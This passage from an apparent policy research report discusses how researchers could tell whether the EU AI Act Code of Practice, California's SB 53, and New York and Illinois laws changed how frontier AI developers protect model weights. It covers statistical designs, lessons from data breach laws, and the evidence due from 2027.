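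The two groups also contain different companies. The earlier revisions came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the later ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's share rose from 56 to 67 per cent while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent. The results also provide little evidence about weights, since only 34 of the roughly 480 material changes concerned security.

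Even the "before" document can be hard to identify. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Meta did this in March 2025 when it narrowed the range of models its framework covered, so its baseline depends on when a researcher downloaded the file. Researchers also need to avoid applying a law to earlier conduct. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, labels Mistral's documentation for a model released in late 2023 as violating a rule drawn from SB 53, which did not exist until 2025.

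A longer series of versions would make this comparison stronger. If a developer's score had risen by one point a year for five years and then by four points in the year of the law, the earlier trend would not explain the jump well. But OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each published only two numbered or dated versions of their main frameworks, which is too few to show a trend.

### Signatories and developers that did not sign

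A second group of developers can help remove the influence of causes that affect everyone. In this method, called difference-in-differences, a researcher measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other. The scores below are invented.

| Average score for weight security, out of 10 | Before the Code | After the Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 4 | 7 | +3 |
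| Non-signers | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1 |

Signatories of the Code gained 3 points and non-signers gained 2, so the estimated effect of signing is the difference, 1 point. A before-and-after comparison of the signatories alone would attribute all 3 points to the Code. The signatories' higher starting score does not matter because the estimate compares gains, but it relies on the assumption that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the Code.

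Researchers can partly check this assumption with older data. If signatories had also gained one point more than non-signers in the year before the Code, the extra point in the table would probably be part of an existing trend.

The larger problem is that the AI Act's duties also apply to the non-signers. Suppose other causes added 1 point to each group's score, while EU law added 2 points to the signatories' score and 1 point to the non-signers'. The scores would match those in the table, but the method would still estimate the law's effect at 1 point. That is half the law's effect on the signatories, and it leaves out the effect on the non-signers.

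The comparison therefore estimates the effect of signing the Code instead of complying with the Act in some other way. It is of almost no use for estimating the effect of SB 53, which can apply to companies in both groups. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those that already had most of the controls had the least to lose by signing. Signatories' scores might therefore have differed from non-signatories' even without the Code.

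There are also few suitable non-signers to compare. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues named Meta and Chinese AI companies as the notable non-signers. Chinese developers work under different regulations, and many publish their weights, so Meta is the only close match for the large American signatories.

Directly comparing companies that signed the Code with those that did not could be misleading. By Zhu's count, the framework that Meta, which had not signed, published in April 2026 added 57 commitments, more than any other revision in the study. It also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened or removed 11. Anthropic, which had signed, added 26 commitments in version 3.0 of its policy and strengthened 4, but weakened, removed or relocated 56. It is more likely that Meta was catching up from a less detailed first version, and that SB 53 and the AI Act gave it reasons to do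 so, than that signing made frameworks weaker. Anthropic could also put its legal commitments in a separate document.

### What a permutation test can show with seven developers

Suppose a researcher scores seven developers, six of which signed the Code, and finds that the non-signer improved least. A permutation test measures how likely this pattern would be if signing made no difference.

If signing made no difference, any of the seven companies could have been the non-signer. The researcher therefore treats each company in turn as the non-signer and calculates how far its improvement falls short of the average for the other six. The p-value is the share of these seven calculations in which the shortfall is at least as large as the actual non-signer's. The test is one-sided because the researcher predicted that the non-signer would improve less, and only differences in that direction count.

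The real arrangement is always one of the seven, so at least one arrangement counts toward the p-value. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/7, or about 0.14, while researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Even if the six signatories multiplied their scores by ten and the non-signer's score did not change, the p-value would still be about 0.14.

| Signatories | Non-signers | Possible arrangements | Lowest possible p-value |
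|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 3 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |

With four companies in each group, there are 70 ways to assign the eight companies to the two groups. The lowest possible p-value in a permutation test is therefore 1/70, which occurs only if the real grouping produces the largest difference of all 70. With a single non-signer, a p-value as low as 0.05 would require at least 20 developers in total.

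Splitting the frameworks into more pieces does not make up for having few revisions. Zhu had 392 material changes, but they came from only eight revisions, and changes within a revision are not independent because the same people at the same company usually make them together. Zhu therefore reassigned whole revisions between groups when comparing developers that described their changes in prose with those that itemised them. There were 56 possible groupings, and an eight-point gap gave a p-value of 0.13. A test that treated every change as independent would have overstated the precision of the result.

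Zhu did not apply this test to the date of SB 53, but the published figures make it possible. With each revision weighted equally, the average share of changes that developers did not clearly identify rose from 63 per cent before the law to 68 per cent afterwards. Of the 56 possible groupings, 16 show a rise at least that large, which gives a p-value of 0.29, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

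A high p-value does not show that a law had no effect, especially with so little data. Because developers chose whether to sign, some other feature of the companies that signed, rather than the law, could explain a low p-value.

### Developers above and below SB 53's thresholds

SB 53 allows a different comparison because its clause on model weights applies only to developers above certain revenue and computing limits. Among developers above the computing limit, one with annual revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, but only the larger has to publish a framework. If developers just above the revenue limit protected their weights better than those just below it, the law would be a good explanation. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

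The design assumes that companies near the line are otherwise alike and cannot choose which side they fall on. However, a developer has some control over its side because it decides how much computing power to use for a model. A fast-growing developer may also prepare for the law before it reaches $500 million, which would make companies on either side look more alike and hide part of the law's effect.

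The more basic obstacle is that very few companies are likely to be both near the revenue threshold and above the computing threshold. The researcher would have to add companies further from the revenue threshold, and would then be comparing very large companies with start-ups. The large companies have more valuable weights, larger security teams and more attention from thieves, so they would probably have better security even without SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but often necessary tools for deciding whom a policy covers, but a threshold that serves that purpose well can still be of little use to a researcher.

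### Comparisons inside one company

Comparing two parts of the same company's work avoids the differences between companies. A new chief executive or a larger legal team might affect every topic in a framework. If the text on topics the law names grew faster than the text on topics it omits, such company-wide changes would not explain the difference well.

SB 53's security clause covers weights but not training methods, which thieves also want, so the theft of training methods is a reasonable topic for comparison. The comparison assumes that both topics would have received equal attention without the law. But legislators chose weights partly because they already mattered, so attention to them might have grown faster anyway. Distillation would be a worse choice because accusations against Chinese developers gave companies a separate reason to write about it in 2026.

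A control on outgoing data can also protect both model weights and training methods. If SB 53 led a company to introduce such a control, its protection of training methods would improve too, and comparing the two would understate the law's effect. Looking for very specific legal phrases avoids some of these problems. For example, Google DeepMind's new wording on "unauthorized modification" matches SB 53, which is stronger evidence of the law's effect than another page about security would have been.

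Both laws also distinguish between published and unpublished weights. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of law, because a developer would stop guarding the secrecy of weights that anyone can download, with or without a law.

A better comparison would use closed models that have become exempt from Commitment 6 because a more capable model is available for download. If a developer relaxed its controls on an old model soon after the exemption applied, this would suggest that it had kept them because of the Code. This inference assumes that the developer had no other reason to relax them at that time, but the more capable downloadable model also reduces the old model's commercial value. The old model may also share servers with newer models, in which case its protection would stay the same whatever the law required. Outsiders also cannot currently see when a developer changes its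 controls on an individual model.

Researchers can also compare the legal document with the voluntary one at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The voluntary document is a good guide to what the company would have written without the law only if the legal document did not influence it. Anthropic's documents do not meet this condition. Zhu found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped the earlier audit plans, which had included sample checks of controls and tests by expert outside attackers. Zhu also found that the subject is now covered by a shorter passage in the compliance framework, with the statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not mention this change.

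The voluntary policy also influences the compliance framework. In July 2026, Anthropic revised a risk threshold in the framework to match a change in the policy. Subtracting one document from the other would measure how Anthropic divides its text between them, which the law only partly determines. Researchers also cannot trace exactly when text moved between the documents, because Anthropic has removed the first three versions of the compliance framework from its website.

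### Evidence of how companies decided

Because there are so few developers, evidence about a single decision may be more useful than statistics. A researcher can follow the decision from the first proposal to the final change and look for signs that would be unlikely if the law had played no part.

Changelogs sometimes contain such signs. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft did not name the law, but the Code requires an assessment at least once every twelve months. Microsoft could have kept the six-month interval, since the Code sets only a minimum frequency. The law therefore seems to have contributed to a weaker promise, though the promise was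 about reviewing the framework rather than protecting weights.

A changelog that does not mention a law is weak evidence that the law had no effect. In Zhu's study, developers did not clearly identify 64 per cent of material changes, and their explanations did not mention 30 per cent even as part of a broader category. They failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. A study that relied on changelogs would therefore tend to miss cases in which a law led a company to promise less. It would also miss xAI, which published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

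Internal documents could provide better evidence. Suppose a developer approved $30 million in May 2026 to encrypt its weights while models run. If the request cited Appendix 4.2 of the Code and set a deadline of 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, the law would be a likely cause. If the developer instead approved the spending a week after a break-in, and the request didn't mention the law, the break-in would be the better explanation.

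A security chief who had wanted the money for years might cite the Code in such a document because it was the argument most likely to persuade the finance department. The law would not have prompted the proposal, but it might have led the company to approve it. An earlier request that the company had rejected would help show that it did.

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but staff may misremember their reasons or give the official version. A company that opposes a law may exaggerate its cost, while one that supported it may want to show that it worked. Researchers could reduce this problem by interviewing engineers and lawyers separately and checking both accounts against dated records. Current employees can also be hard to reach. Mitch and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for their RAND study of AI security but reached relatively few current employees of AI developers.

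### How researchers measured the effect of data breach laws

American data breach laws gave researchers much better conditions for isolating the effect of law. California's law, which took effect in 2003, required companies to notify people whose personal information had been exposed. By the end of 2009, 45 states had adopted such laws, in different years.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used these differences in timing. They used victims' reports of identity theft in each state to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. According to a draft of the study, they divided the period into half-years, which gave 800 observations, and compared states that had a law with states that did not. They controlled for lasting differences between states, changes that affected the whole country, income,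 unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier draft put the reduction at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent. Even with 50 states and eight years of data, the plausible effect ranged from very small to fairly substantial.

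The estimate also changed as more data became available. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an early version, with data up to 2007, found an average reduction of 2 per cent. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quoted the researchers' conclusion at that stage that the laws had no statistically significant effect. A study of SB 53 after one year could likewise find no effect even if the law had one.

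Romanosky and colleagues also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which could have distorted the comparison, and found no such pattern. Researchers should likewise check whether companies with better security were readier to sign the Code. The breach study also had the advantage that victims reported thefts to an agency that published counts for every state. Nobody publishes counts of attempted or successful thefts of model weights.

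The researchers did not use the number of reported breaches as their measure, because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches will raise that number even if security improves. Reports of weight theft to the AI Office would have the same problem. Victims' reports of identity theft were also affected, since news about a breach law might lead more people to report it. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles that mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

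Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured companies' security practices rather than subsequent crimes. Websites often reveal which version of server software they run, and old software is easier to attack. Murciano-Goroff used archived records of these versions for 213,810 companies to compare those based in California with those elsewhere. California's breach disclosure law led companies there to use software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer, a modest effect. Financial companies served as a check because a federal law already required them to disclose breaches, so the Californian law should have changed little for them.

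This design separates what developers do from what they document, which is what a study of model weights most needs to do. But it requires a sign of security that outsiders can observe without the company's help. Outsiders may be able to identify a developer's server software from its website, but not who can copy the weights. Some other duties under the AI Act are easier to check from outside. On the day enforcement began, for example, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted the public summaries of training data that providers had and had not published.

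*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies subject to breach notification laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. This suggests that hiring can be useful evidence of a law's effect when there are enough comparable companies that the law doesn't cover. Kesari (2024) found that the effect of breach notification laws on identity theft depends on what each law requires, such as whether companies must notify regulators as well as consumers. The effects of the Code and SB 53 could also depend on their specific requirements, because a duty to adopt controls could have quite different effects from a duty to describe them.

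To study a 2016 change in California's breach law, Kesari (2022) compared California with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend before the change. This method is designed for cases in which a law affects only one place. In principle, it could be used to compare Meta with a weighted mix of developers that signed the Code, but that would require a long record of scores from before the Code and several companies that resembled Meta, and neither exists.

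More than two decades after the first breach law, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". Research on model weights has far fewer companies to study and only about a year of data, so the same methods are unlikely to settle its question any sooner.

### What security rules in other industries add

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health care. They chose the regimes for their variety and did not estimate what each industry would have done without its rules. They could not draw firm conclusions about which approach works best because there is little public data on how secure the covered organisations were.

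The health care case shows why companies' own statements can be a poor measure of security. The US health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments to check whether hospitals, insurers and others protected patient data. When it began to audit a sample of these organizations, it found widespread failures, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors confirm their own compliance, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked required controls, including multi-factor authentication.

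If frontier developers behave like health care organisations, a study of the developers' frameworks would overstate how much their practices improved. The comparison is limited because health care rules cover more than a million organisations, many of them small and without security experts. Frontier developers are few and rich, so they have less excuse for missing basic controls, and a regulator could realistically audit all of them.

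The chemical rules are the closest parallel to the Code. They set 18 security objectives, let each high-risk facility choose how to meet them, and required it to submit a plan for review. The legal authority for these rules expired in 2023, so researchers can test whether facilities kept their controls after the government could no longer enforce them, which they cannot do for AI. If facilities did keep them, the rules may not have been the main reason for the controls by then. But facilities might also keep equipment because they had already paid for it, so the test would work better for recurring costs, such as guards and inspections.

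Nuclear operators must regularly report security-related events and performance figures to their regulator, and a researcher could follow these records over time. But the regulator directs more inspections to plants with repeated or serious problems, so its inspection findings do not represent the average plant. The AI Office's evidence on weight security would be similarly unrepresentative if it questioned only the developers it was most worried about. To estimate the law's effect across the industry, the Office would need to collect the same evidence from every developer.

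### GovAI's study of delayed releases

In June 2026 researchers tried to attribute AI developers' behaviour directly to regulation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the US.

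The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Figueiredo (2026) made this contrast the headline of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

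Part of the design is strong. Release dates are public, and the same model's American release shows when the company was ready to offer it. Comparing the EU with the UK also helps, because their data protection laws are similar. GovAI attributed the higher number of delays in the EU to stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If that is right, what regulators do with a law can matter as much as its text, so researchers have reason to treat the start of the EU duty and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers as separate dates.

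The report is weaker on causes, because a company may prefer to blame regulation for a delay caused by a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product, and public sources may contain only the company's explanation. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews that European regulation had "led" companies to delay or withhold models, which is a firmer claim than the report's "tentatively attribute".

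GovAI's method of recording each decision with its date, the company's stated reason and the rival explanations would also suit changes in weight security, but its comparison between regions would not. A company can release a model in the US while holding it back in Europe, whereas a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from whichever data centre is easiest to enter. A developer that strengthens its security for the EU therefore has good reason to do so everywhere, which leaves no part of the company unaffected by EU law to use as a comparison.

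## What later evidence could settle the question?

The most useful new public evidence will probably come from Illinois, which requires independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Several other documents are due from January 2027, but most will either show what developers write or count incidents that seldom involve model weights. The AI Office already has better evidence in the Model Reports that signatories send it, but the Code sets no date for publishing findings from them.

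### What is due, and who will see it

| Date | Evidence | Publisher | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027, then yearly | Summary of critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably, without names |
| 1 January 2027, then yearly | Summary of whistleblower reports | California's Attorney General | Probably, without names |
| At least once a year | Framework reviews under SB 53 | Each large developer | Only if the developer materially changes its framework |
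| From 1 January 2027 | Frameworks under New York's RAISE Act | Each large developer | Yes, with redactions |
| Early 2027, if its financial year ends in December | First annual report as a listed company | Anthropic | Yes |
| From 1 January 2028, yearly | Summary of incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services | Goes to the governor and legislators, without names |
| From 2028, yearly | Independent audits | Each large developer, in Illinois | A summary and a redacted report |
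| By 1 January 2029, then yearly | Summary of incidents | Illinois's emergency management agency | Goes to the governor and legislators, without names |
| No date | Findings from Model Reports | AI Office | Only if the Office chooses |

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of official reports, confirms the date of the first incident summary. The register has space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the summary. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the same starting date for the whistleblower summary.

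California's incident summary is unlikely to reveal much about weights. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services must combine the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Public records law does not cover the underlying reports. Johnson (2025) noted that readers will not learn which models were involved. Developers also do not have to report a theft of weights if it injures nobody. New York and Illinois copied this limit, so their summaries will have the same gap.

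By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which developers SB 53 covers. A change could lead to evidence about security, although the recommendations themselves will contain none. If the legislature lowered the revenue threshold, the weight clause would apply to a new group of companies from a known date, and researchers could compare them with companies already covered.

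### Results to expect under each explanation

Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they see the evidence, because people can fit almost any finding to their theory afterwards. The table does this for three explanations: that the law changed how developers protect their weights, that it changed only their documents, and that it changed neither.

| Evidence | Real effect | Change on paper only | No effect |
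|---|---|---|---|
| State incident summaries | Probably no thefts listed | Probably no thefts listed | Probably no thefts listed |
| Whistleblower summaries | Staff report weak controls, and companies fix them | Staff report that practice falls short of the framework | Reports show no link to the legal duties |
| Framework revisions | More detail on weights, with new controls dated to the months before a duty began | More detail, but no new controls | No more added detail on weights than on topics the laws leave out |
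| Illinois audits | Controls installed shortly before a legal deadline, at companies without earlier plans | Detailed frameworks, failing controls | Working controls that predate the laws and drafts |
| AI Office findings | Many companies adopt the Code's controls just before a legal date | Complete Model Reports, but controls missing on inspection | Controls follow new models or break-ins, whatever the legal dates |
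| Securities filings | New weight controls, with a legal duty given as the reason | More text about regulation, same security | Security and its description unchanged |
| End of a state duty | Companies drop controls | Companies drop text but keep controls | Companies keep both |

The state incident summaries cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict the same result. Summaries of whistleblower reports would help only if the Attorney General says how many of the reports concern model weights. Even then, an increase in those reports could mean that employees feel safer reporting because SB 53 protects them.

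If a developer installed a security control just before a legal deadline, researchers would still have to check whether something else caused the change, such as the release of a more capable model.

### New York requires more detail

SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A company can therefore finish a review without changing anything, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described the requirement as a duty to update every year. The company does not have to publish the review either, so an unchanged framework in 2027 could follow a careful review or a very brief one.

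New York's RAISE Act provides a better test because it changes one part of the duty on a known date. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". California and Illinois use the same clause, which also appears in New York's codified law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The laws differ in the sentence that introduces the list of topics, where California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

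If OpenAI replaces its promise of "regular review" of access to sensitive systems with a review every three months in January 2027, New York's wording would be a likely cause, particularly if OpenAI cites it in its published justification. If frameworks stay as vague as before, developers either think they already give enough detail or do not expect New York to enforce the difference.

Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, so its yearly review under SB 53 is due at almost the same time that New York's duty begins. That overlap would make it harder to tell which law prompted a change. Developers can also meet New York's standard in the full document and then redact the part on weights to protect their cybersecurity. Researchers should therefore compare the redactions as well as the text, since both New York and California require developers to explain them.

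New York can also ask for more information without a new law, because Section 1429 lets the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting or publication rules that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask when each developer adopted its main controls on weights. Those dates would be more useful than another description of the controls for judging whether legal duties changed them. A developer that breaks New York's law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

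### What Illinois's auditors will check

In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's law as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted audits in the California and New York laws but did not get them.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year and give it the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act sets no date for the first report, so some may not appear until late 2028 or after.

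METR (2026) calls these procedural audits, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. Such an audit would still give the public more information about weight protection than it has now. A clean audit is much better evidence when the developer's framework is specific, because the Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises that two people must approve every use of its weights, the auditor can check the approval records, but almost any arrangement would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" controls.

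The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but the Act's examples concern senior staff and their powers. The Act does not require mock attacks or a record of when the company installed each control. Without those dates, an auditor could confirm that a control works without establishing whether the company had it before any law applied. Auditors could easily add the dates to their reports, and a developer whose effective controls predate the law would have good reason to let them.

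Even Illinois officials may not see the full audit results. The Act gives the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General access to the audit report "with redactions", and developers may redact it to protect their cybersecurity. Developers may also require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to copy documents.

The audits could change security before anyone publishes one. If several developers tighten access to their weights in late 2027 and no other event explains it, the approaching audits would be a plausible cause. This would be evidence that Illinois's law works, but it would reveal little about the Code or SB 53.

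### What the AI Office could publish

The AI Office could inform outsiders without naming any company or describing any weakness. The simplest way would be to publish the share of developers that meet each objective in Appendix 4 of the Code. If it reported that nine in ten keep track of every stored copy of their weights, the public would learn that most of the industry meets that objective, although some developers may have done so for years before the Code.

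The dates when developers adopted each control would be better evidence of cause. The figures below are invented. They compare a control that Appendix 4 lists with a similar one that it omits.

| When ten developers adopted the control | Listed in the Code | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| January to June 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| January to June 2026 | 4 | 1 |
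| Not yet | 1 | 4 |

Developers adopted both controls at the same rate until 2026. Then, in the six months before the Commission could impose fines, four developers adopted the control listed in the Code and only one adopted the unlisted control. Greater fear of theft in general would probably have increased adoption of both, so the Code is the better explanation for the difference. The comparison would still be weak if the listed control were cheaper or more useful against new threats.

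With so few developers, even anonymous figures from the Office could help a thief. If the Office reported that one developer in ten has no register of its weights, a thief could try all ten. The Office could wait to publish until the last developer has closed the gap, or combine several controls into one figure. It should also say whether its staff tested the controls or accepted the companies' descriptions, since only a test could expose a company that complies only on paper.

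These figures would also need to cover the same companies each year. If the Office reported on six large developers one year and added ten smaller ones the next, the share meeting an objective could fall even if every company had improved.

### What listed companies must tell investors

US securities law could require a developer to disclose a theft of weights that it need not report under SB 53. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. This applies even if nobody is injured. The theft of Anthropic's most capable model would very probably be material, because the company's value depends on its models. However, the company decides what is material, and the US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that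 would endanger national security or public safety.

The 2023 rules also require companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage material cybersecurity risks, who oversees this work, and whether they use outside assessors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were publishing these descriptions before August 2025, when the EU duty began, so researchers can compare them with later ones. Anthropic has no annual reports from before that date.

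The descriptions cover the whole company and need not mention weights. The most useful change would be a new passage in which a company names a legal duty as its reason for protecting weights. A longer warning about fines under the AI Act would show only that the company's lawyers were aware of the law. If a company reported a theft, investors would learn that its defences had failed once, but not how many thefts the law had prevented.

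### If Congress overrides the states

If a federal law cancelled the state duties, researchers could test whether developers reduce their commitments once they no longer have to keep them. Congress had considered such a law but had not passed one by November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still working through similar questions.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, one of two proposals under discussion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose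 catastrophic risks. DLA Piper added that the federal government would license the organisations that audit these developers.

Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would also override state AI laws, but would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to pass a law before the November elections was almost gone, though a few senators were still trying.

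Both drafts would replace the state duties with federal ones, so neither would show what happens when legal duties are simply removed. Developers that kept their frameworks under the House draft might just be complying with its new disclosure rule, and those that strengthened their security under the Senate draft might be worried that the government would block a model. Repealing SB 53 alone would be a better test, but from 2027 New York's law would still require a public framework.

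If the American duties no longer applied, the EU duty would continue, so developers would have little reason to remove controls that the Code requires. The change would appear first in public documents, because a company could stop publishing its full framework without breaking the Code. If several companies did so within months, that would be strong evidence that state law had caused the disclosure, but it would show nothing about their security.

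As with the expired chemical security rules, the best evidence of company practice would be controls with recurring costs. If a company kept paying for outside mock attacks after every legal duty had ended, the law was probably not its only reason for doing so.

A three-year override would be especially informative because the state duties could return when it ended. If developers removed text from their frameworks when the duties stopped and restored it when they resumed, fear of theft or commercial value would be hard to credit as the reason. But developers that expected the duties to return might leave their frameworks unchanged, which would hide the effect.

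If the threat of enforcement has kept companies' promises vague, some companies will probably make more specific ones when the legal duty ends. xAI, for example, might restore its claim to be secure against non-state thieves.
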